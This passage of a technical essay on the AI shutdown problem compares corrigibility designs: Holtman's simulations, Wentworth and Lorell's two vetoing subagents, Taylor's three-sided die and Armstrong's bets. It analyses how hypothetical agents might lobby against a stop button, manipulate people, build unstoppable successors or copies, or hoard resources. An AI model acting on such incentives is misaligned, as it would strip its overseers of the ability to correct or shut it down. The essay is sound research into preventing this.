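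Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press. Holtman adds a correction that works like Bob's device. When the button is pressed, the correction equals what an agent pursuing U_N could still achieve from the factory's current state minus what an agent pursuing U_S could achieve. With this correction, the agent stops lobbying at every level of lobbying power Holtman reports.

Starting from the current state also avoids a gap in the earlier formula, which is undefined when the agent knows for certain that people are about to press: there are then no unpressed cases to average over. And it removes most of the appeal of managing the news. Holtman let his agents build a button-pressing arm and gamble on making 20 cars or none. An agent with a correction based on Soares and colleagues' formula gambled at all five odds he tried, from 0.3 to 0.7. With Holtman's correction, the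 agent refused at 0.3 and 0.4, was indifferent at 0.5 and gambled above that, as the odds alone would justify. (It still built the arm when it gambled, because the arm was free and came with the bet. Holtman expects a costly, optional arm to go unbuilt.)

The agent still doesn't prepare. In one simulation, it chooses to interrupt production in the sixth step to improve the petrol line, but people press the button before it has built any cars on the improved line. In another, the agent can give up one car at step three to prevent electric-car production from being disabled at step ten. The uncorrected agent gives up the car, but the corrected agent keeps it and makes nothing after step ten.

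Holtman's remedy is to penalize the agent 10,000 points in any step that begins in a state from which an agent pursuing U_S could expect fewer than 5 points. With this penalty, the corrected agent gives up the car at step three and goes on making electric cars. This supports Armstrong's argument, because the agent prepares only once Holtman has made it care about U_S before the change.

Holtman then tested which successors the agent would build. It could build a second petrol line run by either a subagent that stops on a signal or one that never stops, at the same cost. With the correction alone, the agent was indifferent between the two subagents, but with the penalty it built the one that stops. Holtman also tried applying only 90% of the correction, which leaves the agent with some concern for U_S. That agent also built the stoppable subagent, but it resumed a little lobbying.

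### The dispute over successors

John Wentworth's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes a rival design in which both objectives influence the agent's actions before the shutdown button is pressed. It warns that an agent following only U_N until then might build U_N-maximising agents that resist shutdown. In the discussion that followed, Wentworth objected that Holtman's agent would do this. He argued that before the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it will pursue U_N forever, so it should prefer successors that ignore the button rather than be indifferent to them. A defender of Holtman replied that the simulator clearly shows otherwise and asked for a concrete case.

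In Wentworth's example, the agent chooses once between two machines, each of which makes one car per step. One makes petrol cars forever. The other makes petrol cars until people press the button and electric cars afterwards.

In Holtman's simulations, each step of delay reduces the value of a point by 10%, so a machine that earns 2 points per step forever is worth 20 and one that earns 1 is worth 10. Under his formulas, the correction leaves the agent after a press with the value under U_N from then on, which is 20 for the machine that ignores the button and 10 for the one that obeys it. The agent therefore builds the machine that ignores the button, and Wentworth is right about the correction on its own. Holtman's simulation showed indifference only because his stoppable subagent waits for a signal from the main agent, and a main agent pursuing U_N would never send it.

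The penalty reverses this choice. After the press, the expected value of U_S is −20 with the machine that ignores the button and 10 with the machine that obeys. The cut-off is 5, so the agent loses 10,000 points in every later step only with the first machine. (Before the press, the penalty can apply to both.) Wentworth expected, with less confidence, that his objection would also apply to the version with the penalty, but with these numbers it doesn't.

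Part of the disagreement concerned Holtman's proof that the agent will protect the U_S inside its own utility function. The term that cancels U_S appears on both sides of the comparison in the proof, although Wentworth, who strongly suspected a mistake, guessed that Holtman had forgotten it. This term subtracts what an agent with the original U_S could achieve, so an agent that tampers with its own U_S does worse after the button press and is not compensated. If the agent damages the factory instead, the subtracted amount also falls, which compensates the agent in full. The proof can therefore be sound even though it doesn't cover Wentworth's example, in which the agent builds a separate machine.

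### What the penalty leaves open

Even with the penalty, Holtman's claim about successors is weaker for those that do only part of a job. In his factory, U_S counts finished cars, so a subagent that makes only petrol engines never lowers the score, and the agent has no reason to make it stoppable. Holtman expects advanced agents to seek control over such subagents anyway, since their plans may change. This is plausible, but he does not prove it.

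He also considers requiring every subagent to be stoppable, but finds it hard to say what counts as a subagent. Suppose the agent subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. After the press, the agent would presumably stop the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money. This is the same difficulty Armstrong has with successors, except that here the possible subagents are people.

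The minus sign in the correction also gives the agent an incentive to lower the imagined result being subtracted, since that raises its own score. Holtman found that his agent would build a device to detect an agent running purely on U_S and sabotage its electric-car production. The device would never activate, because the real agent runs on the combined utility function, but it would lower the imagined result. Holtman removed this incentive by revising the correction, but his proofs for the revised agent still assume that it can always keep its utility function intact.

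Wentworth complained that the design relies on repeated patches that are unlikely to generalise, and Holtman's defender agreed that the fixed penalties were unsatisfying. With this penalty, the agent will give up as many as 10,000 points per step to keep U_S above the cut-off, but nothing to raise it further. In the factory example, one car was enough to stay above the cut-off. If staying above it required nearly all the staples that the world's metal could make, the same penalty would make the agent hoard metal from the first step.

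## Models that give weight to both objectives before the change

A more direct approach than Holtman's penalty is to have the agent weigh both U_N and U_S when it chooses its first action, then drop one once it sees whether people have pressed the button. Such an agent should stay ready for the change and gain nothing by making it more or less likely.

### A repair from a comment thread

Nate Soares, first author of *Corrigibility*, announced the paper in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, which he posted as So8res (2014) on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. In the comments, two readers using the names Karl and lackofcheese worked out a different correction.

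Karl's proposal came first. After the button is pressed, Karl's agent receives U_S, plus the best U_N it could still have achieved from its actual situation, minus the best U_S it could achieve. (The comment attaches this formula to the wrong case, evidently by mistake.) The formula has the same effect as the adjustment to Bob's pay, so the agent still chooses its first action for U_N alone.

lackofcheese wanted the agent to prepare as well. A first attempt had it maximise the U_N it expected if the button stayed unpressed plus the U_S it expected if people pressed. Karl replied that this invites manipulation from both sides, because the agent would gain by causing a press when the news is bad for U_N and by preventing one when the news is bad for U_S. The next attempt was:

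U = U_N + the best U_S still attainable, if the button stays unpressed
U = U_S + the best U_N still attainable, if people press the button

"The best still attainable" is the highest value that any second action could reach, given the first action and what the agent has observed.

If the button has not been pressed when the agent chooses its second action, its choice can't change the second half of the sum, which describes what it could have done for U_S. The agent therefore picks whatever is best for U_N. If the button has been pressed, only U_S still depends on the agent's choice, so it shuts down.

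Now go back to the first action, and let N and S be the best values of U_N and U_S that it leaves attainable. If the button stays unpressed, the agent achieves N and also gets credit for S. If people press, it achieves S and gets credit for N. With a weight of q on the replacement and a probability p of a press, the expected utility of the first action is

(1 − p) × [(1 − q)N + qS] + p × [qS + (1 − q)N] = (1 − q)N + qS

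As under utility indifference, p drops out, but this time S remains. In the earlier machinery example, when q is 0.01, the total is 0.594 without the stopping routine and about 0.603 with it, so the agent includes the routine.

lackofcheese describes the result as an agent that chooses its first action as if it will have to shut down with a fixed probability, whatever it observes. Karl's version is the limit as that probability goes to zero. So8res added that choosing the weight is the same as choosing the relative scale of the two utility functions: someone who wants odds of two to one in favour of U_S can just double U_S. So the arbitrary unit of U_S, which made the simplest rule fail, is still something people have to choose, although a poor choice now leads to too much or too little preparation and no longer to a fight over the button.

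However, p drops out only if N and S are the same after a press as they would have been without one. lackofcheese stated that the agent should be indifferent to whether an event counts as a press, but not to the press as a physical event. If pushing the button also lowers U_N by knocking over a vase, the agent has a reason to prevent the push. What people do after pushing the button can affect U_N far more than a broken vase would.

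lackofcheese also worried about high stakes. An agent might decide that it must take over the world in order to save it, start building an army of subagents, and conclude that making them stoppable isn't worth the added risk of failure. Scaling up U_S to prevent this would let it swamp U_N in small decisions. lackofcheese's answer was to write U_S so that large failures to stop score much worse than small ones. This pulls against the simplest cheap objective, which gives 1 for a successful shutdown and 0 otherwise. With q at 0.01, an agent with that objective will never give up more than about 0.0101 of U_N to protect its shutdown, however many subagents are involved.

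### Supposing the button's state

So8res replied that his group had recently found something similar. The method seemed to him to meet all five requirements, though he wasn't yet confident in it. He restated it using causal interventions, a form of the counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues had suggested trying.

A falling barometer usually means that a storm is coming, but someone who pushes the needle down with a finger learns nothing about the weather. The notation do(needle down) stands for the supposition of the finger. In the same way, do(pressed) supposes that the button goes down for no reason connected with anything the agent or the people around it have done. With E[ ] for an expected value, the restated formula is:

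U = U_N + E[U_S | do(pressed)] if the button stays unpressed
U = U_S + E[U_N | do(unpressed)] if people press the button

When So8res later spelled out the calculation, he took the expected value from the agent's viewpoint before it observes anything. Read literally, this again gives the agent a reason to use an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. After heads, the agent gets the real 10 points of U_N. After tails, the arm presses the button and the agent gets the 5 points it expected before the toss. Its expected total from U_N is 7.5 with the arm and 5 without it. lackofcheese's formula avoids this because it uses the U_N the agent could still achieve after seeing tails, which is 0.

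For longer sequences, So8res suggested a separate correction for every possible history of actions and observations. This should close the gap whenever the coin lands at a step before the press. It is also demanding, because the agent would repeatedly have to estimate the value of a future it won't have. lackofcheese asked whether the errors in those estimates might be systematic. So8res thought they could matter for successors, because a second agent pursuing the same utility function, with the first agent's expectations written into it, would probably look for places where those expectations were wrong.

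### Taylor's three-sided die

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, turned the two suppositions into physical events. Her agent faces a button that people can press only at one particular time. Before then, a hidden three-sided die decides whether the button will work normally:

| Roll | Probability | What the button does | What the agent's utility counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | ε | A hidden mechanism holds it up, however hard anyone pushes | (1 − q) × U_N |
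| Press | ε | A hidden mechanism pulls it down, even if nobody touches it | q × U_S |
| Neither | 1 − 2ε | It goes down if someone pushes it | Nothing |

The agent sees the button but never the die. If ε is 0.001, the button works normally in 998 cases out of 1,000, and in all of those the agent scores zero whatever it does. Only the two rare rolls can affect its choices, so it maximises

ε × {(1 − q) × E[U_N | do(unpressed)] + q × E[U_S | do(pressed)]}

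The factor ε shrinks the value of every option equally, so it doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. Taylor set q to one half. Setting q close to zero gives a variant of utility indifference.

Such an agent obeys the button because the button's position is evidence about the roll. If the agent sees the button down, the roll was either Press or Neither. A roll of Neither is worth nothing to the agent, so it acts as if the roll was Press and pursues U_S. If the button is still up, it pursues U_N for the corresponding reason. It has no motive to push the button or guard it, since pushing makes no difference in either of the cases that matter to the agent.

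Taylor predicted that the agent would gather resources before the moment when the button may be pressed and put off important decisions until afterwards, because knowing which objective it has is valuable. Suppose it has 100 tons of steel, each ton makes one paperclip or one staple, and 10 tons will rust if it waits. If U_S counts staples and q is one half, making paperclips at once has an expected value of 50, while waiting has an expected value of 90. The agent therefore waits, and the people who wanted paperclips get none until that moment has passed. If U_S is instead a shutdown that needs only one ton, the agent can hold back that ton and start using the other 99 immediately. An objective that needs few resources removes most of the reason to delay, except for decisions that would make shutting down harder.

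*Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a similar agent. It would go to a little trouble to learn whether its button had been pressed, or to repair the circuit breaker, but it would ignore a hand moving towards the button. It also wouldn't avoid stepping on a button left on the floor, because it has no strong reason not to press it.

### Two subagents with vetoes

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and David Lorell describe an AI with two subagents. The first maximises E[U_N | do(unpressed)] and the second maximises E[U_S | do(pressed)], each using the AI's observations so far. Either subagent can veto any action, in which case the AI takes a default action instead.

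*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why the agent has two subagents. Suppose people want an agent that never gives anything up to change the button's state. It must refuse to trade an outcome with the button pressed for a good outcome with the button unpressed, and it must also refuse to trade it for a slightly better unpressed outcome. If it were indifferent between the pressed outcome and each unpressed one, it would also have to be indifferent between the two unpressed outcomes, but it prefers the better one. So its preferences must contain a gap, meaning a pair of outcomes that it neither ranks nor treats as equal. A standard expected utility maximiser has no such gaps. Two subagents with vetoes can produce one, because a move from either outcome to the other makes one subagent worse off.

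Wentworth and Lorell expect three things to follow:

- The subagents will bet all their influence on the button. Each supposes that the button will end up in the state that favours it, so each thinks it is certain to win. After the button's moment, the winner controls the AI completely.
- The first action must be at least as good as the default under both objectives. The shutdown subagent would therefore veto a successor that pursued U_N forever, if such a successor did worse on U_S than the default.
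- Neither subagent will try to influence the button, because neither supposes that anything in the world affects it. The proposal is least confident about this one, and mentions bets with outsiders as a possible way for the incentive to return.

One reader proposed a counterexample to the third claim with three equally likely situations: people press the button, people leave it alone, or the AI gains control of it. The first two are worth 0 to both subagents, and the third is worth 6 under U_N and −6 under U_S. If the AI presses the button in the third situation, U_N averages 0 over the unpressed situations and U_S averages −3 over the pressed ones. If it leaves the button up, the averages are 3 and 0, so both subagents would agree to leave it up. But this calculation averages each utility over only the situations in which the button ends up in the relevant state. Under do(...), each subagent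 supposes the same button state in all three situations, so the averages are 2 and −2 whatever the AI does. The reader accepted that the example had used ordinary conditional expectations.

The default action is harder to choose. It should be harmless, which makes "do nothing" the obvious candidate, but U_S must rank some other outcome above it. If doing nothing is already the best possible outcome for the shutdown subagent, the subagent will veto everything else and the AI will never do any work.

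Whether a cheap U_S helps depends on where the default leaves the AI. Take the earlier halving example. If the default leaves the AI with no units, an offer to work on U_N while reserving seven raises the chance of a successful shutdown from 0 to about 0.992. The shutdown subagent agrees, and the price is small. If the default already provides the seven units, there is less than 0.008 left to gain. The subagent would then veto any plan with a 1% risk of spoiling the shutdown, however productive the plan was, because nobody has anything more to offer it. (A staple-maximising subagent would be easier to win over, since more steel always helps it.)

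One reader suggested adding an action that does nothing except give the shutdown subagent an extra point. This might work, since the subagent assumes the shutdown button will be pressed and could agree to let the AI work until then in return for the point afterwards. The point would have to be large enough to make up for the risks of that work.

The subagents' vetoes rule out some plans but don't determine which of the remaining plans they choose. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the U_N subagent, so that people could see how the AI behaves when it mostly pursues U_N. They leave open how to do this. A reader doubted that it was possible, since either subagent could demand an equal share and threaten to veto every plan otherwise.

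The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from game theory, picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains over the default. Suppose the subagents divide 100 units, the default gives neither of them anything, and U_N rises by 1 for every unit it receives. The rule reserves 6 units for the halving shutdown, because 94 × 0.984 is the highest product for any whole number of units. If U_S counted staples, the rule would reserve 50. The rule also removes the need to choose a relative scale, because multiplying U_S by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000 and leaves the deal unchanged. People do need to choose the default carefully, because the gains are measured from it.

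Another reader asked whether the shutdown subagent would veto long-term investments, since it is sure that shutdown will come before they pay off. The reply was that this depends on U_S. It clearly helps if U_S takes few resources to pursue. A staple-maximiser that expects to take control tomorrow loses from every ton of steel that goes into a factory opening next year, while a shutdown subagent that already has the small reserve it needs loses nothing.

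The design assumes that the two subagents negotiate, although each could gain by destroying the other and its veto, a problem the proposal lists as unsolved. Extending the design also adds vetoes. If people may press the button at any time, the proposal needs one subagent for each moment at which the first press might come and one for the case where it never comes. Critics pointed out that a design covering many different instructions would need vastly more. If each of 1,000 subagents independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a plan, about one plan in 23,000 would get through. Fixing a single U_S in advance limits the number of subagents, and those for neighbouring moments would want nearly the same things, so their objections would not be independent.

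### Bets on a broken button

The agent in Taylor's model acts as if it would be unaffected by someone pushing the button. She pointed out that someone with ordinary beliefs could exploit this by offering the agent bets that make sense only if the button is broken.

A ticket might cost 50 paperclips and pay 1,000 if people push the button and the button stays up. If the chance of a push is one half, the ticket is worth 500 paperclips to the agent after the roll Block, so the agent buys it. With ε at 0.001, the ticket actually pays once in 2,000 times and is worth half a paperclip on average. The U_N subagent in Wentworth and Lorell's design would buy it too. Their design contains no hidden mechanism, so the ticket might never pay. The shutdown subagent has no reason to object, because 50 paperclips more or less don't affect how well the AI shuts down.

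An opposite ticket might take 50 units of steel and return 1,000 if the button goes down without anyone touching it. An agent whose U_S counts staples would accept this bet too. An agent that needs nine units for a shutdown and already has them would not, because another 1,000 units can raise its chance of success by at most 1 in 512. A U_S that needs few resources therefore protects the agent from foolish bets on the U_S side, but not from those on the U_N side.

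A replacement objective that needs few resources also allows some bets that make sense for the agent but harm its owners. Suppose a contract gives a stranger 1,000 tons of steel if people press the button, and gives the agent one extra ton if they don't. An agent that will need only nine units after a press has little reason to refuse. Its beliefs about whether the button will be pressed hardly matter, since it has no use for the steel after a press. People who want their steel back would have to include that in U_S, which would make U_S harder to specify.

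lackofcheese's formula does better with the first ticket. It uses the agent's real probabilities for what it will observe, including the tiny probability that a push fails, so the agent declines. Its weakness is that it gives credit after a press for U_N that the agent will never pursue. With a low enough q, the agent would sign away the equipment it needs for a safe stop in exchange for ten tons of steel, deliverable only after a press, when it will have stopped making paperclips.

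In the discussion of the two-subagent design, one reader replied to this objection that a corrigible agent will probably have to be inefficient in some ways, and that losing some bets may be tolerable. The reader also suggested adding a third subagent with ordinary beliefs, whose only aim would be to make money from the bets between the other two. This would bring the AI's working probabilities closer to reality. It might also restore the incentive to influence the button, and nobody in the discussion had a good argument either way. Another reader thought that an agent that acts on false beliefs at all does not solve the original problem, which was to design an agent that is otherwise as capable as any other.

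### People who try something else

Taylor credits her second problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky. If people push the button and the agent carries on, they might try to stop it by force, with bombs in her example, which would lower U_N. This case matters to the agent's choices because half of its utility concerns runs in which a mechanism holds the button up.

Suppose U_N is 0.6 if nobody interferes and 0.1 if people resort to force, and they push the button half the time. When the roll is Block, the expected value of U_N is 0.35. If the agent could manipulate people beforehand so that they would never use force, and doing so lowered U_N by 0.05, the expected value would be 0.55. The agent can't tell which roll it has, so it manipulates people every time, including the 998 times in 1,000 when the button works. Telling people not to use force when the button fails would remove the motive for manipulation,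 but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic. She attributes both of her problems to the agent neglecting the most likely case, in which the button works. She would prefer a form of indifference that avoids causal counterfactuals, but is unsure whether one exists.

Using lackofcheese's formula instead does not avoid the problem. After a press, the agent gets credit for the best U_N it could have reached by carrying on. If people would have responded to that with force, the credit might be 0.1 instead of 0.6, so with q at one half the agent loses 0.25 from each press. It then has a reason to prevent the press itself, which is arguably worse.

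A U_S that takes few resources to pursue does not reduce the agent's incentive to manipulate people. That incentive comes entirely from U_N, and a shutdown objective that doesn't address manipulation gives the agent nothing to weigh against it. Adding a penalty for manipulation to U_S could help, but people would then have to define manipulation.

*Stop button* intervenes on whether people want to press the button, rather than on the button itself. Its agent gives equal weight to two suppositions. In one, somebody wants to press the button, and the agent does well if the button goes down and the agent stops. In the other, nobody wants to press it, and the agent does well on its original objective. This seems to solve the problem of Taylor's bombs, because people who don't want to stop the agent have no reason to use force.

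The change also gives the agent a reason to keep the button within reach, because it does badly under the first supposition if anyone who wants to press the button can't. Designs that intervene on the button lack this advantage. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's proposal noticed that both subagents depend entirely on an accurate reading of the button but have no interest in whether people can reach it, so they might agree to lock it in a vault full of sensors. Wentworth and Lorell concede that their AI would not actively maintain the button, or mind if the operators died as a side effect of its work. A commenter on So8res's post raised a similar case in 2014, in which people press the button with a robotic arm and a paperclip-maker might dismantle the arm for its metal without intending to resist anyone. Giving weight to U_S doesn't prevent this, because the agent supposes that the button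 is pressed anyway.

But *Stop button* has its own gaps. Its agent might set up elaborate monitoring of people for any sign that they want to press the button. It has no incentive to connect its other projects to the button, so it could stop on command while its drones carried on. A critic on the same page noted that the agent has a positive incentive to exploit this, because it could satisfy both halves of its utility function by building a copy of itself with no connection to the button and then pressing the button. U_S requires only that the button goes down and this machine stops, which is so easy that the agent can achieve it while its copy pursues U_N.

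A capable agent might also not accept the supposition. *Stop button* proposes training the agent in simulations where people's wish to press the button never depends on what the agent does. Critics replied that an intelligent system would notice that this fits badly with everything else it knows about cause and effect, and that after training it would see people react to its behaviour and realise that the situation had changed.

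*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* proposes another way to deal with failed attempts, based on what people would have chosen if the agent had not interfered. The agent considers some default action, works out which objective people would have picked after it, and judges its real actions by that objective.

The page's test case is a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. People are equally likely to choose U_N or U_S. A win lets the agent raise the chosen one to 1; without a win, U_N is worth 0 and U_S is worth 0.5. If the agent leaves the choice alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325. Forcing people to choose U_N exactly when the ticket wins would give it 0.75 under one of the ordinary corrections. Under the new rule, cases where people would have chosen U_S still count as U_S cases, and a win no longer improves them because the agent uses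 it on U_N. The score falls to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent leaves the choice alone.

Under this approach, the agent aims only to learn what people would have chosen, so it has no particular reason to preserve the mechanism by which they choose. A commenter applied this to shutdown. Suppose patient people would never switch off an AI that does nothing, and impatient people would. The agent then tries to find out which kind it is dealing with. If it decides that they are patient, it may ignore a shutdown command that they give because of something it has done, which is presumably when they most need the command to work.

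### Armstrong's deal

Armstrong found a different fault in So8res's formula. In his example, the agent's second action doesn't matter, people are going to press the button, and U_N will be 0 unless the agent accepts an offer. Someone proposes that the agent give up 1 unit of U_N and receive 2 if the button doesn't count as pressed. The button does count as pressed, so accepting simply costs 1. But the formula credits the agent with the U_N it would have had under do(unpressed), and in that imagined case it pays 1, receives 2 and comes out 1 ahead. It accepts. After a hundred such deals it has lost 100 units of U_N and its utility function records a gain of 100. (Armstrong calls this blackmail, though he admits that it probably needs a better word, since nobody threatens anything.)

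So8res agreed after working through the wording. He separated the flag that records whether the button is pressed from everything else the agent observes, including people's hands. The supposition changes only the flag. The agent therefore refuses an offer that pays 2 if people don't push the button, because it still believes they have pushed it and expects nothing back. It accepts an offer that pays 2 if the flag reads "unpressed". Anyone who can make promises about the imagined world can therefore get the agent to pay in the real one.

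The same offer works on Wentworth and Lorell's U_N subagent, which supposes that the button is unpressed and so expects to receive its 2 units. The shutdown subagent could veto the deal only if the payment reduced U_S. At least as written, lackofcheese's formula avoids this problem because it evaluates U_N at the observation that actually occurred, where the 2 units never arrive. The agent treats the press as a real event with real consequences, which protects it here but also causes its weakness with Taylor's bombs.

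So8res tentatively suggested having the agent act as if nobody else could observe the flag or base a decision on it. He thought this would be very hard to set up and "horribly hacky". Armstrong noted that the offer exists only because of a quirk in the agent's own algorithm, which at least marks it as unusual. To him, a rule against all such offers seemed too rigid. He wondered about a probabilistic version but didn't work one out.

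If nobody is going to press the button, someone could also reverse the deal by asking the agent for 1 unit of steel now and promising 2 if the flag reads "pressed". An agent with staples as its U_S would keep handing over steel as long as the weights made the exchange look worthwhile. An agent that already has nine units set aside for the halving shutdown would gain only about 0.0015 on U_S from two more, so it would have very little reason to accept. Armstrong's original deal targets U_N, and it works just as well however few resources U_S requires.

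## How much the agent spends on preparing

In the models that count both objectives, people choose the weight q, but how much the agent saves also depends on what U_S rewards. The following example is invented.

An agent has one unit of resources. It sets aside a share x for U_S and uses the rest for U_N, which is then worth √(1 − x). The square root means that more resources always help, but each addition helps less than the one before. The agent chooses x to maximise

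(1 − q)√(1 − x) + q × v(x)

where v(x) is the value of U_S that a share x can buy. Suppose first that U_S is open-ended, with v(x) = √x. The agent moves resources across until a little more would add as much to one side as it takes from the other, which happens at

x = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

Now suppose that U_S can be fully satisfied with few resources, with v(x) rising linearly to 1 at x = 0.01 and staying there. Saving the full 1% lowers U_N by about 0.005 and raises U_S by 1. The agent therefore saves 1% if q is above about 0.005, and nothing if q is much lower.

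| q | Saved for open-ended U_S | U_N still achieved | Saved for cheap U_S | U_N still achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001% | almost 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 1% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 99.4% | 1% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 5.9% | 97.0% | 1% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70.7% | 1% | 99.5% |
| 0.8 | 94.1% | 24.3% | 1% | 99.5% |

The agent sometimes saves more for the cheap objective than for the open-ended one, as it does for weights between 0.005 and about 0.09. But at q = 0.01, its savings are enough to achieve all of the cheap objective and only about 1% of the open-ended one. The main advantage of the cheap objective is that the reserve stays the same over a very wide range of weights.

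### Nobody knows the right weight

That range matters because there is no natural way to choose q. Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, consider an agent that is unsure which of several sets of preferences it should follow. The agent could weight each utility function by the probability that it is the right one and add them up, but a function with a wider range of values would then have more influence, even though its unit is arbitrary.

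Fallenstein and Stiennon show that a utility function's probability and range affect the agent's decisions only through their product. They rescale these products to add up to 1 and call the result loudness. If U_N has a probability of 0.99 and a range of 1, while U_S has a probability of 0.01 and a range of 99, both have a loudness of 0.5. The weight q is a loudness, so an accurate forecast of how likely people are to press the button would not be enough to determine what q should be.

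They consider rescaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1, but a different way of rescaling would give different loudnesses. The 0-to-1 scale could also have odd results for a switch. If the best conceivable outcome under U_N is a galaxy full of paperclips, an ordinary day's output would be worth almost nothing compared with a successful shutdown.

The sharp limit at 1% makes the cheap objective look less sensitive to a bad weight than a real one would be. A smoother version gives the agent 1,000 units, each worth 0.001 under U_N. Spending a unit on U_S then gives up the equivalent of 0.001 × (1 − q)/q in U_S, and the agent keeps spending until the next unit would gain less than that. The table uses the two shutdown examples from earlier and a staple objective that gains 0.001 per unit.

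| q | Units saved if each halves the chance of failure | Units saved if failure falls as 1/(r + 1) | Units saved for staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 31 | any number |
| 0.9 | 13 | 94 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 16 | 314 | 1,000 |

In the halving case, doubling the ratio of q to 1 − q adds about one unit to the reserve. Even if the galaxy of paperclips cut the value of each unit under U_N to 10⁻⁴⁰, an agent with q at 0.5 would reserve only 132 units. In the slower case, quadrupling the ratio roughly doubles the reserve, and an agent with q at 0.99 reserves nearly a third of everything it has. People who can't choose q accurately would therefore want an objective for which further precautions quickly lose value.

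### When the stakes rise

An objective that takes few resources to pursue does not protect against a weight that is too low for the stakes. This is lackofcheese's worry about an agent that wants to take over the world to save it. If U_N is multiplied by 1,000 in the one-unit example, reserving 1% of resources lowers U_N by about 5 points, while a successful shutdown still adds only 1 point of U_S. The agent then prepares only if q exceeds about 0.83. At q = 0.5, it reserves nothing, even though it could secure the shutdown with 1% of its resources.

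One response is to multiply U_S by 1,000 as well. lackofcheese objected that U_S would then dominate small decisions, which is clearly right for an open-ended U_S. Once U_N returned to its ordinary scale, an agent with q = 0.5 would save 99.9999% of its resources for U_S. With the U_S that takes few resources to pursue, it would still save 1%. In the smoother halving example, it would save 19 units instead of 9.

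Scaling up a U_S that takes few resources to pursue therefore wastes fewer resources than lackofcheese feared, but the objection still applies to risk. With U_S scaled up and q at 0.5, the agent would refuse a job worth one point of U_N if it raised the chance of a failed shutdown by more than 0.1 percentage points. Much useful work probably carries risks of that size.

lackofcheese preferred to write U_S so that larger failures score worse. Suppose a failed shutdown costs 1 point if it leaves one machine running and 1,000 if it leaves an army of subagents running. In the halving example with q at 0.5, the agent saves 9 units when only one machine is at stake. If the army also makes each unit worth 1,000 times as much under U_N, the agent again saves 9. Without the larger penalty it would save none, so the remedy works here. If an equally dangerous army offers only ordinary gains on U_N,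 the agent saves 19 units.

Whether U_S still takes few resources to pursue depends on how the precautions work and how many separate ones are needed. If the chance of failure falls as 1/(r + 1), the agent saves 999 of its 1,000 units in the case of the army with ordinary gains. One signal that stops every subagent might take nine units, but 1,000 separate stopping mechanisms at nine units each would take 9,000, which is more than the agent has. The agent could avoid needing them by not building the army, which may be what people want.

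The earlier test for cheapness is also too lenient when failures differ in size. It requires 99% of the possible improvement, which takes 7 units in the halving example however large the penalty. With the army, those 7 units leave an expected loss of 7.8 points, several times the loss from the certain failure of a single machine. The agent would need to spend 17 units to bring the army's expected loss down to the level that 7 units achieve for one machine. A limit on the expected loss would be a better test than a percentage.

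Large penalties cause other problems. In one of Holtman's simulations, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent petrol cars to remove the correction term from its utility function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. After Holtman adds a 10,000-point penalty for changing the function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006.

But he warns that in a world as complicated as ours, too high a penalty would lead the agent to divert a lot of resources to guarding against remote hazards such as giant meteorites. Such a penalty would also help an attacker who threatens to change the function unless the agent hands over two petrol cars. The cars are worth 4 points, so counting only the penalty, the agent should hand them over if it thinks the threat has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being carried out. A shutdown objective with a very large penalty for rare disasters would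 create the same incentives. Capping the penalty would limit them, but the agent would then treat all failures at or beyond the cap as equally bad.

### Preparing for an unknown objective

So far the agent has known which U_S it might receive. Stuart Armstrong's resource-gathering agent is a model of what happens when it doesn't. It has the utility function

U = X × u + (1 − X) × (−u)

where u counts paperclips and X, which the agent can't affect, will turn out to be 1 or 0 with equal probability. This is the agent described earlier that gathers resources before it learns whether to create paperclips or destroy them. *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015) describes it as an agent interested only in instrumental goals, meaning things that are useful for achieving other goals.

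A theorem in *Guarded learning* explains why the agent benefits from waiting. Let w be the weight on creating paperclips and 1 − w the weight on destroying them, and let f(w) be the best expected score the agent can reach if w never changes. With r units of resources, a plan to create r paperclips scores r when w is 1, 0 when w is one half and −r when w is 0. A plan to destroy r paperclips has the opposite scores. The agent picks the better plan at each weight, so f is V-shaped, with height r at both ends and 0 in the middle.

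According to the theorem, f is convex (a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it) if the agent's utility depends only on its actions. The score of any fixed plan is a straight line as a function of w, and f follows the highest of these lines. In the paperclip case, an agent expects 0 if it acts before learning X and r if it waits, so each extra unit of resources makes waiting worth one more point.

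Uncertainty about its future objective gives an agent a motive to gather resources without limit only when the possible objectives are open-ended. An agent that is unsure whether people will ask for one cup of tea or one cup of coffee needs water, a kettle and both ingredients. It gains by waiting for the order, but a second kettle adds very little.

The agent also has a reason to resolve its uncertainty without learning anything about what people want. *Guarded learning* proposes a penalty for steering the choice towards one objective, but finds that an agent with equal weights would still build a subagent that picks an objective at random and commits to it. The penalty does not prevent this because the random choice favours no objective on average. In the paperclip example, the random choice would raise the agent's expected score from 0 to r, just as real information would.

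Even the resource-gathering agent prefers some resources to others. Armstrong imagines an official who decides how many paperclips there should be. The agent would try desperately to get that post but care little about the equivalent post for staples. He suggests spreading the uncertainty over many utility functions, each paired with its opposite. A reader objected that an agent can't be completely ignorant about its future utility function in any usable sense, because any proper set of probabilities will make some actions better than others. The objection seems right, but the agent can be a useful model of accumulation without being perfectly neutral.

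Armstrong originally hoped to subtract a resource-gathering agent from an ordinary one, leaving an agent that pursued its goals without gathering power. A comment on the *Forum digest* rejects the subtraction but says resource-gathering agents have other uses.

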